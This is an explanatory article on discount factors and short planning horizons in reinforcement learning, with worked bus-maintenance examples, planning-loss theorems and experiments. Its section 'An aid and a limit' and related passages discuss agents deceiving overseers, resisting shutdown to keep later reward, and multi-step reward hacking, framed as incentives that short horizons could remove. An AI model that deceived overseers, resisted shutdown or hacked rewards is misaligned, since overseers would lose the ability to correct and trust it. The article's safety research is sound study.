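# Discounting and short planning horizons in AI: aids to limited planners and limits for safety

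## What a discount factor and a planning horizon do

A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its planning horizon is how far into the future it looks when choosing. An agent with a low discount factor behaves much like one with a short planning horizon. Both ideas are basic to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Economists also use discount factors to describe how patient people are.

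### Decisions in steps

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, gives a small example that simplifies a 1987 study of bus maintenance by the economist John Rust. A manager looks after a single bus engine, which is in one of two states, low mileage or high mileage. In each period the manager takes one of two actions, keep or replace. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. A low-mileage engine that the manager keeps has an even chance of becoming high-mileage by the next period, a high-mileage engine stays high-mileage until the manager replaces it, and replacement always brings back low mileage. The manager earns a reward of 1 for keeping a low-mileage engine, 0.2 for keeping a high-mileage engine, and minus 0.5 for replacing either. A policy is a rule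 that assigns an action to every state, such as "keep at low mileage, replace at high".

"Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, as Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains. If a high-mileage engine became more likely to fail with every further month of use, two states would be too few.

Some activities break naturally into episodes, such as games of chess, and training adds up the reward over each one. Engine maintenance has no natural end, so a plain sum of its rewards can be infinite. A manager who earns 0.2 in every period forever and one who earns 1 both collect an infinite total, so the totals can't be used to tell who did better.

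### The discounted sum and the effective horizon

Discounting repairs this by multiplying each reward by γ once for every step it lies in the future. The discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the steps after it. With γ below 1 and rewards that stay within some bound, the sum is finite, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

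If every reward is 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ). This number, called the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps matter to the agent. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 it is 1, and only the immediate reward counts.

In the bus example, the best policy depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, replacing a high-mileage engine is worth 4.31 in discounted reward and keeping it for one more period is worth 4.08, so the manager replaces it. Replacement reduces the immediate reward by 0.7 (the 0.5 charge plus the 0.2 that the old engine would have earned) but increases reward in later periods. Below a γ of about 0.61, the discounted later gains no longer make up for the immediate loss, and the best policy is to run the worn engine for ever.

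An agent can have 1 point now or 10 points in 20 steps. Waiting is worth 10γ²⁰, which equals 1 when γ is about 0.891.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Present value of 10 points in 20 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.12 | take 1 point now |
| 0.891 | 9.2 | 1.00 | indifferent |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.22 | wait |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.18 | wait |

The agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10 steps and still waits 20 for the larger prize. Exponential discounting shrinks distant rewards but never to zero, so a large enough prize is worth waiting for at any distance. Even the agent with γ = 0.8 would wait 20 steps for anything above 87 points. An agent with a hard cutoff at 10 steps, however, ignores all rewards after that point, so it takes the single point however large the later prize is. This difference matters for safety because the prize at the end of a long-range plan could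 be very large.

### Four things called "horizon"

Writers on AI use "horizon" for at least four quantities, and a statement that is true of one can easily be false of another.

One is how late an outcome can come and still matter to the agent. Myopic agents, of which there are several kinds, give no weight to what happens after a short time.

Another is how far the planning algorithm looks. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1950 why a chess program cannot look to the end of the game: with about 30 legal moves in each position and 40 moves a side, Rawat recounts, there are some 10¹²⁰ continuations. Shannon's design therefore stops at a fixed depth and scores the positions it finds there. The program's goal lies at the end of the game, and its search covers a few moves. How much search a task needs also has little to do with how long the task lasts. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan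 (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined 155 game environments with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In about two-thirds of them an agent plays perfectly if it compares only its next actions, scoring each by the average result of random play afterwards. (Their "effective horizon" measures the look-ahead that a task demands, and is a different quantity from 1/(1−γ).)

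Training also has a horizon, called the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps of future reward that the training process credits to an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it through the episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a form of myopic training that credits an action only with its immediate reward, which corresponds to γ = 0 and an effective horizon of 1. The paper points out that agents trained this way can still behave coherently over longer stretches. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

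The last quantity, and the one most often in the news, is the length of task that an agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can act alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.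 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures for 26 AIs and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples on this scale are not equal steps in ability.

All four can differ in one agent. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to rewrite its payroll program in another programming language. A skilled engineer would need a week for this, so the task is a week long in METR's sense, even if the agent finishes in an afternoon and 600 actions. Before each action, the agent compares sequences of the next twelve. Its developers trained it by grading every action separately, so its optimisation horizon is one action. Its goal is for the program to still pay people correctly at the end of the year, months after the job is over. Each of these four lengths could be called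 the agent's "horizon", and someone who knew three of them could not work out the fourth.

### Whose discount factor, and what it stands for

A planner can also use one discount factor to plan and be evaluated with another. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the task and determines how good a policy is, from the guidance discount factor, which the planning algorithm uses to compute the policy. Engineers can change the guidance factor freely. Some tree-search programs set their search depth to 1/(1−γ) steps, where γ is the guidance factor.

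The planning loss is the value, judged by the evaluation discount factor, that the agent gives up by following the plan computed with the guidance factor instead of the best plan. Jiang and colleagues take the largest such loss over all states. In the bus example, with an evaluation factor of 0.9 and a guidance factor of 0.5, the computed plan is never to replace an engine. Judged at 0.9, that plan is worth 2.00 from a high-mileage start, compared with 4.31 for the best plan, and 3.45 from a low-mileage start, compared with 5.34. The planning loss is the larger of the two differences, 2.31. The planner in this example has the exact transition probabilities, so a lower guidance factor can save computation but cannot improve the plan. Jiang and colleagues prove that a lower guidance factor can improve the plan when the model is estimated from limited data.

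The evaluation factor needs a justification, and the literature offers more than one. The factor may represent a real preference. In economics, Rawat writes, the discount factor is a fact about a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption, which researchers try to estimate. Even there, a constant γ is only an approximation. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites measurements in which humans and animals discount hyperbolically, with a curve that falls more gently at long delays than an exponential curve.

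γ may also stand for the probability that the activity continues. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that if the process stops after each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does, then the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. One of their examples is someone shutting down a robot. An agent with γ = 0.99 faces a 1% chance of termination at each step and runs for 100 steps on average, which is again the effective horizon. A constant γ misdescribes the situation if the agent's behaviour affects whether people stop it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) instead uses a survival probability that depends on the costs the agent has accumulated so far.

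Very often, however, γ is a setting of the algorithm rather than either of these. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting. It keeps sums finite, guarantees that standard methods of computing values settle on one answer, and makes learning estimates less noisy but adds some bias. In their experiments, a higher γ slowed learning and a lower one led to worse policies.

The three readings of γ can produce the same behaviour on a fixed task, but they have different implications when circumstances change. If γ is only a setting, engineers who get a more accurate model have reason to raise it. If γ reflects real impatience, a more accurate model gives the agent no reason to become patient. If γ reflects a risk of shutdown, anything that lowers the risk lengthens the horizon.

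### What it means to plan better

Planning capacity is how well an agent foresees and searches the consequences of its actions. Its three parts are the accuracy of the agent's model of the world, the amount of search it can do, and the skill it gained in training, which lets it choose good actions or judge a position well without any search.

The checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959 illustrates the separate roles of a model, a search and a scoring formula. Its model was perfect, since the rules of checkers determine exactly what each move does. It searched to a limited depth. Its skill came from a formula for scoring positions. After each move, the program adjusted the formula to bring the position's score closer to that of the next position. Rawat reports that after learning from 173,989 moves in checkers books, the program without any look-ahead picked the book's move,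 or rated only one other move above it, 64% of the time. With look-ahead, it followed the books much more often.

Skill can partly replace search. In the game environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, how far ahead an agent must look depends on the policy it starts from, and their measure predicts when a pre-trained policy will help. Something similar may hold for language models, which do much of their planning by writing out intermediate reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without this written reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. That time has doubled about once a year since 2019, far more slowly than METR's figure. The two measurements use different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly show how much written reasoning adds, but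 the difference in pace suggests that the parts of planning capacity grow at different rates.

How greater capability affects the need for a short horizon depends on which part of the agent improves. A short horizon that compensates for a bad model loses its purpose once the model is good, even if search still takes a lot of computation. More computing power removes a different reason for looking only a few steps ahead. An agent with enough learned skill may choose actions for their distant results with very little search.

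### An aid and a limit

Engineers shorten an agent's horizon to help it, because an imperfect planner often does better, or needs less computation, when it ignores the distant future. Some safety researchers propose shortening the horizon to limit what the agent has an incentive to do. An agent that gives no weight to next month gains nothing it values by deceiving its overseers now for an advantage then, or by resisting shutdown to keep a later reward available. Farquhar and colleagues have the related aim of stopping training from teaching multi-step reward hacking (getting high reward by behaviour the designer did not want). They expect some loss of performance and do not recommend their method for today's systems.

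Occasionally one setting does both jobs. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) trained agents to trace nerve fibres through brain scans. For most of the agents, the best discount factors were between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. One explanation the paper offers is that short-sighted agents have less reason to loop around inside the white matter collecting extra reward.

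As a planner improves, engineers have less need for a short horizon and will tend to lengthen it. But a short horizon becomes more valuable for safety, because a capable planner could do more harm with a long one. It is much less clear whether the limit would still hold in an agent that plans well, and how much useful work it would prevent.

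## Short horizons as protection against an inaccurate model

A planner rarely knows the true transition probabilities of its task. It usually estimates them from a record of past steps, then computes the best policy for the estimated model as though the model were correct. Jiang and colleagues proved that a lower guidance factor can improve the plan in this situation. The improvement comes from reducing the effect of the model's errors, not from saving computation, since the planners in their main experiments solved every estimated model exactly.

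### An unlucky sample

The bus manager from the previous section can make this mistake with very little data. Suppose the evaluation factor is 0.5, which makes the best policy never to replace an engine. The manager doesn't know how fast engines wear and has watched four low-mileage engines for one period each. All four stayed at low mileage, which happens one time in sixteen when each engine's true chance of doing so is one half. In the resulting model, a low-mileage engine never wears out, and owning one is worth 1/(1−0.5) = 2. Replacing a worn engine then seems to be worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and keeping it 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the manager replaces it. Under the true probabilities, this policy lowers the value of a worn engine from 0.40 to 0.20.

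A manager who plans with a guidance factor of 0.4 avoids the error, because replacement is then worth 0.17 in the same faulty model and keeping is worth 0.33. Below a factor of about 0.47, no transition probabilities could make replacement the better choice, so sampling error cannot lead the manager to choose it.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of mistake planner overfitting. The term comes from statistics, where a very flexible formula can match every quirk of a small dataset and then predict new cases badly. Statisticians respond by using less flexible formulas when data are scarce. Jiang and colleagues applied this idea to planning. The samples used to build the model correspond to the dataset, the policies that might turn out to be optimal correspond to the candidate formulas, and the guidance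 factor controls how many candidates there are.

### Fewer policies to choose from

Their first theorem makes the last point exact. It concerns Π(γ), the set of policies that are optimal at discount factor γ for at least one choice of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 this set contains a single policy, provided each state has one action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, the set can gain policies but never loses any. If the best available reward is not the same in every state, then for some γ below 1 the set contains at least |A| to the power |S|−2 policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

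There are |A| to the power |S| possible policies, so Jiang and colleagues describe the final set as almost all of them. With 10 states and 2 actions, the final set is guaranteed to contain at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. In the bus example, the set grows from one policy to two when γ passes 0.47.

The claim about γ = 0 is immediate, because an agent that counts only the present reward has no use for transition probabilities.

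The set never loses a member as γ rises, because a policy that is optimal in some world at a lower γ is also optimal in some world at a higher one. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, and we slow its world down so that the state repeats with probability of about 0.91 at each step. At γ = 0.99, every policy is worth exactly ten times as much in the slowed world as it was in the original at γ = 0.9, so the policies rank in the same order and the same one is optimal. This construction works for any pair of discount factors γ < γ′ if the probability of staying in the same state is (1−γ/γ′)/(1−γ).

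To prove the claim about large γ, we take the state with the highest reward and another state whose best reward is lower, then choose any policy for the remaining states. We build a world in which the action this policy chooses always leads to the first state, where the agent stays forever, and every other action leads to the second, where it also stays forever. If γ is high enough, the permanent difference in reward outweighs anything an action earns immediately, so the chosen policy is optimal.

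The theorem leaves open whether the set grows gradually or jumps at some value of γ. If it jumped, the discount factor would be a poor way to limit the number of policies, because no setting would allow a moderate number. Arumugam and colleagues drew random transition probabilities for problems with 10 states and 2 actions and counted the different optimal policies. The count rose smoothly, roughly as 11e^γ − 10, which is 1 at γ = 0 and about 20 at γ = 0.99. That is far below the theorem's 256, because random draws seldom produce the contrived problems used in the proof.

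### The planning-loss bound

The second theorem limits the planning loss. Suppose the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each state-action pair. With probability at least 1−δ, the planning loss is no greater than

R(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + (2R / (1−γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π(γ)|/δ) / 2n )

where γₑ is the evaluation factor and γ the guidance factor.

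The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which would remain even if the planner had a perfect model. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ), and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ.

The second term bounds the loss from planning with an estimated model. For each state, action and candidate policy, the estimated value is an average over n samples. Each sample can lie anywhere between 0 and R/(1−γ), so the average can be further from the true value when the horizon is longer. The logarithm appears because the estimates have to be close for all candidate policies at once. An error in one step also affects the values of earlier steps, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). The 2 covers the worst case, in which the estimate is too low for the best policy and too high for the one the planner picks.

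*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which value errors do grow with the square of the horizon, so the squared horizon in this term doesn't come only from the method of proof. An agent earns a reward at every step after the first, but its model wrongly includes a small chance, at each step, of entering a state where rewards stop for good. If that chance is one in a thousand and each reward is 1, the model's estimate of the total reward is off by 0.045 over 10 steps and by 4.8 over 100, so a horizon ten times as long makes the error about a hundred times as large.

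An example with 10 states, 2 actions, an evaluation factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05 shows how the two terms trade off. If the number of policies is set to its maximum, 1,024, at every γ, the bound becomes 100 − u + 2u²√(13.6/(2n)), where u is the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

| Guidance γ | Effective horizon | First term | Bound, 100,000 samples per pair | Bound, 1,000,000 samples per pair |
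|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| 0.967 | 30 | 69.7 | 84.9 | 74.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50.0 | 91.3 | 63.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0 | 165.0 | 52.2 |

With 100,000 samples of each pair, the bound is lowest near γ = 0.967, and with a million it is lowest just under 0.99. From about 1.1 million samples onward, it is lowest at the evaluation factor. Below that number, the effective horizon that minimizes the bound grows with the square root of the number of samples, so a planner needs a hundred times as many samples to justify planning ten times as far ahead.

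These datasets are very large for a problem with 20 state-action pairs, yet the guarantees are still weak. Total discounted reward in this problem lies between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. With 27 or fewer samples per pair, the bound is above 100 at every γ and therefore rules out no possible loss. The experiments below had between 2.5 and 25 samples per pair on average. The theorem therefore explains why a shorter horizon can help and in which direction the best γ moves, but it cannot predict the size of the benefit or the best γ for a real dataset.

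The example also raises a doubt about the explanation based on policy counts. Going from one candidate policy to all 1,024 raises the second term by only 43%, because the count is inside a logarithm and a square root. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 increases the factor 1/(1−γ)² ten-thousandfold. In a problem this small, nearly all the protection in the bound comes from limiting how large the errors in the values can be, rather than from reducing the number of policies. The count matters more in large problems, where its logarithm can grow in proportion to the number of states.

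The theorem also requires known rewards. If the rewards could vary freely along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every γ, so lowering γ would not shrink the count. For estimated rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove a second bound that replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can match random noise. This measure rose steadily with γ in 10,000 simulated problems, but they did not prove that it always does.

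### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. From each state, each action led to one of five possible next states with random probabilities. The average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the evaluation factor was 0.99. Each dataset contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with ten random actions from a random starting state. For each problem and amount of data, the researchers drew 1,000 separate datasets, estimated a model from each, and computed that model's optimal policy at guidance factors from 0 to 0.99.

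Policies always improved as γ rose when evaluated in the estimated model, but in the true problem their loss followed a U-shaped curve. It was high at γ = 0, fell to a minimum at an intermediate value, and rose again towards 0.99. More data lowered the whole curve and moved its minimum to a higher γ. Averaged over all the problems, the best guidance factor stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. The best factor also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual problem, so the shift was not an effect of averaging. Arumugam and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same result.

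A similar pattern appeared when the planner had an exact model but too little time to search it. UCT is a search program that chooses an action by sampling possible futures from the current state. Jiang and colleagues tested it on RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. They let UCT sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per decision and varied how many steps ahead each one ran. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A small sample of futures is in effect an inaccurate model of the states near the current one, so limiting the depth protects against its errors in the same way.

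In practice an engineer cannot test against the true problem and must choose γ from the data alone. The researchers tried cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, computed policies from two of them at each candidate γ, and scored these policies at the evaluation factor in a model estimated from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score. No fixed guidance factor did well at every sample size, but the factors chosen by cross-validation came close to the best fixed one at each. A known weakness of cross-validation is that a model estimated from a small validation set looks less random than the real problem and can favour short-sighted policies.

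### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

Many reinforcement learning systems never build a model. In temporal-difference learning, for example, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. After a step that earns reward r and leads from state s to state s′, it moves V(s) a little way towards r + γV(s′). In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) worked out the exact effect of lowering γ in this procedure.

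The size of each correction depends on the difference r + γV(s′) − V(s). Simple algebra turns this into

(γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s) ]

The bracket contains the ordinary correction at the full evaluation factor, with rewards scaled up by γₑ/γ, plus a term that pulls V(s) towards zero. Adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the learner's objective, with λ = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ), produces the same term. An agent that learns with the lower factor therefore produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as one that learns with the evaluation factor, the scaled rewards, a smaller learning rate and the penalty. For an evaluation factor of 0.99, λ is 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and 0.49 when γ is 0.5.

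Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser. It suppresses extreme estimates, which are often due to luck when there is little data. Amit and colleagues compared the lowered discount factor with L2 regularisation, the usual penalty on the size of a learner's parameters. The two brought similar gains in 1,000 random problems on a four-by-four grid.

In the grid experiments, lowering γ helped most when there were few samples. It also helped more when the samples were spread evenly over the states than when they were concentrated on some of them, and more when the process mixed slowly. A slowly mixing process takes many steps to reach a point where its state depends little on where it started, so a short record covers only a small part of the possible situations.

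The results with simulated robots were less regular. The agents had at most 200,000 steps of experience, and the researchers scored them on total reward with no discounting. Discount factors around 0.99 did best at 200,000 steps, and lower factors generally did better with less experience. But results differed widely between tasks, and sometimes the parameter penalty worked better than a lower discount factor. Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best value separately for each task and amount of data.

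In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) clarify why uneven data weaken the effect. They prove that planning with a lower discount factor gives the same policy as keeping the full factor and blending every estimated transition distribution with one fixed distribution, the same for every state and action. If the evaluation factor is 0.99 and the guidance factor is 0.9, the fixed distribution gets a weight of 9% everywhere, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action that the agent has tried 1,000 times therefore receives 100 imaginary observations, while an action it has tried ten times receives one. This is backwards, because the planner should distrust its model most where it has the least data. Rathnam and colleagues found that adding the same number of imaginary observations to every state-action pair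 outperformed a lowered discount factor across their test problems.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset without trying actions out. They interpret a lower discount factor as pessimism, because it yields the policy with the best worst-case performance across a set of models. In these models, the next state comes, with a small probability ε, from an unfavourable distribution that the agent's action doesn't affect. The corresponding guidance factor is (1−ε)γₑ. Their guarantee uses an ε that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. If γₑ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1 for some dataset, a hundred times as much data reduces ε to about 0.01 and raises the guidance factor from 0.891 to about 0.980.

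Hu and colleagues also conclude that poor coverage calls for a lower discount factor. They measure coverage by how well the data include the situations that the best policy would visit. Their conclusion need not contradict the finding that uneven data make a lower factor less useful, because records of an expert at work are very uneven but still cover those situations well. A dataset may also need strong regularisation even if lowering the discount factor is a clumsy way to supply it.

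Other methods can protect against an inaccurate model without shortening the horizon. Arumugam and colleagues had a planner assume that it would take a random action some fraction of the time. This assumption lowers the estimated value of plans that depend on a precise sequence of moves in a faulty model. The loss curves were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor, and the best amount of randomness fell as data accumulated. An engineer concerned only about model errors therefore has no special reason to choose a short horizon.

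### Prior knowledge, blurred observations and the structure of the task

Experience with related tasks can make a model more accurate without more data on the task at hand. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a sequence of 15 related problems, with only five samples of each state-action pair per problem. The agent combined its new samples with an average of what it had learned from earlier problems, giving the average more weight when the problems were more alike. When the problems were closely related, the best guidance factor rose from below 0.5 early in the sequence to above 0.7 later on, compared with an evaluation factor of 0.99. When they were only loosely related, earlier experience helped little and the best factor stayed near 0.5.

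An accurate model therefore permits a longer horizon, wherever its accuracy comes from. If the result carries over from these small problems to large neural networks, an agent that starts a task with broad knowledge from earlier training is more like Khetarpal and colleagues' agent at its fifteenth problem than at its first. It could plan far ahead in surroundings where it has hardly any direct experience.

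How much reward a planner loses by using a short horizon also depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified properties of the task that limit this loss when the planner's model is accurate. One is action variation, which measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0 to 2. At 0, actions have no effect on the next state, so taking the highest immediate reward is optimal. Another is value variation, the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy. When this difference is small, it matters little which state the agent ends up in.

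These properties give a much tighter limit than the first term of the 2015 bound. In the bus example, with an evaluation factor of 0.9 and a guidance factor of 0.5, the actual planning loss is 2.31. That first term limits the loss to 12, once the rewards are shifted to start at zero. The structural formula, with an action variation of 2 and a value variation of 1.07, limits it to 4.27.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended this analysis to planners with inaccurate models and to agents that cannot see the full state. They use the Blackwell discount factor, which exists for every finite problem and above which the best policy no longer changes. In the bus example it is about 0.61, so a manager with an accurate model chooses the same actions at 0.7 as at 0.99. Raising the guidance factor past this point does not improve the policy and exposes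 the planner to more model error.

Partial observability tends to lower that threshold. Lefebvre and Durand created 10,000 random problems with 10 states, then merged states so that an agent received only eight, six, four, two or one distinct observations. Blackwell factors tended to be lower when there were fewer distinct observations. An agent that can't tell its situations apart is less able to steer towards good ones and gains less from looking ahead. With a single observation, planning for immediate reward alone was optimal.

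They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, at five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest factor did best. With moderate noise, lower factors could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The experiment covers one game with ten agents per setting, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Still, noisy observations differ from scarce data because they remain a reason for a short horizon even when the agent collects more data from the same sensors. Better sensors might remove that reason, as might a memory that combines many observations.

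### What remains when the model is accurate

As the number of samples grows without limit, the second term of the 2015 bound vanishes, leaving only the first term, which is zero when the guidance factor equals the evaluation factor. An accurate model therefore justifies raising the guidance factor to the evaluation factor, but there is no theoretical reason to go higher. A planner that did so would be solving a different problem from the one it is scored on, and would be more exposed to any remaining errors in the model. If the task specifies an evaluation factor of 0.5, the planner's effective horizon is 2 steps even with a perfect model.

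As the model becomes more accurate, the statistical reason for a short horizon disappears, leaving only the preference the task itself specifies. Better data about transitions don't fix a fault in the reward, however, such as one that invites reward hacking.

It is harder to say which model is better when the models are neural networks. The theorems concern tables of probabilities, which converge on the true values as samples accumulate. Researchers usually rank learned world models, which predict the next state of an environment from raw observations, by their error one step ahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of such a model, whose one-step errors varied sevenfold, on a task called TwoRoom. The more accurate versions planned better at short range, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions at long range because the planner overshot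 its goals.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces a failure of long-range planning with a good model to the way the planner scored predicted states. With the original scoring rule, success fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. A short horizon would have hidden this fault without fixing it. With a rule based on how soon the agent could reach the goal, success was 98% at both distances, and under a sound scoring rule the most accurate model also worked best for long-range planning. However, the new rule did poorly with a less accurate model whose predictions drifted away from realistic states.

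The statistical reason for a short horizon will also fade at different rates within one agent. A model can be very accurate in familiar surroundings and close to guesswork elsewhere, and an agent that moves on to larger and stranger tasks may always have few samples from some region. A single discount factor can't account for these differences. The methods of Rathnam and colleagues set the amount of regularisation separately for each state and action, so an agent can plan far ahead where its model is reliable and stay cautious where it is not.

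The horizon can grow without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer who reruns cross-validation whenever new data arrive will tend to get a higher guidance factor each time, until the procedure settles near the evaluation factor, which stays fixed as data arrive, or at some lower value that yields the same policy.

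## Short horizons as a saving in computation and learning error

Even a planner with an exact model can have good reason to look only a few steps ahead, because the computation needed to compare plans grows very quickly with their length. Long horizons can also make learning less accurate, because an agent that estimates the value of an early action from the values of later ones carries their errors into its estimate. Engineers shorten searches and chains of learning steps to limit this computation and error, but the agent usually still pursues goals that lie far beyond the end of the search.

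### The cost of looking far ahead

With A actions available at each step, there are A to the power d sequences of d actions. Two actions give about a million sequences over 20 steps and about a trillion over 40. In small problems, many sequences pass through the same states, so a planner can store one value for each state instead of listing the sequences. This works for the bus engine, which has only two states, but chess has far too many positions.

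Every learning algorithm is slow in the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a task with T steps and A possible actions at each step on which it needs roughly T × Aᵀ/2 steps of experience for an even chance of finding the best policy. The task rewards only one sequence of actions, and a failed attempt gives almost no hint about which one.

A learned model adds errors that grow with depth. To look several steps ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next, so an early mistake distorts everything after it. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on this growth. Suppose that the model's one-step error is never more than ε, and that two nearby states are at most L times as far apart one step later. After k steps, the prediction is off by at most

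ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the limit is 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. L is below 1 for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, where its exact starting point soon stops mattering, and above 1 for a ball balanced on a ridge. L also determines how much a better model helps. If errors grow as fast as the limit allows, halving the one-step error doubles the usable look-ahead when L is 1, but adds only about seven steps when L is 1.1.

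*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) measured how prediction errors grew on recordings of robot movements. One model predicted two seconds ahead by chaining up to 16 short predictions, and another covered the whole interval in a single jump. The chained model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the single-jump model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds. Searching through more plans can lead to a worse choice, because a planner that compares thousands of them is likely to pick one whose value the model overstates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation.

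The best planning depth can vary from state to state. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to estimate how much error its model would accumulate from each state and to rely on long simulated paths only where that error was low. They tested it in a four-room maze with a model that was exact in three rooms and entirely wrong in the fourth. An agent with a fixed simulation length failed to learn, while the adaptive agent outperformed both that agent and one that used no model. Such remedies reduce compounding error, but none of the known ones eliminates it, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026).

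### Estimated values at the end of a short search

A planner can stop after k steps and add an estimate of everything that comes later. It then scores a sequence of actions by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

where sₖ is the last state of the search and V(sₖ) is the estimated discounted reward from that state onward, called the terminal value.

The earlier bus-engine figures have this form, with k = 1. At γ = 0.9, replacing a worn engine costs 0.5 now and leads to a low-mileage engine worth 5.34, so replacement is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31. Looking one step ahead is enough because the 5.34 already includes all later rewards.

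Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can take 1 point now or wait 20 steps for 10 points. If it searches three steps ahead and ignores anything later, it finds no reward for waiting and takes the single point. If it adds an accurate terminal value of 8.43 for the state three steps ahead, waiting is worth 0.99³ × 8.43 = 8.18, the same value a 20-step search would find. A short search therefore imposes a hard cutoff only if the agent also counts everything beyond the search as zero.

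Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used terminal values to help simulated robots avoid collisions. In one example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the right-hand route later runs through a puddle that lowers the reward. The puddle lies beyond the search depth, but the learned terminal values reflect it, so the robot goes left. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost in such manoeuvres falls exponentially with search depth, though the computation needed for the search also rises exponentially.

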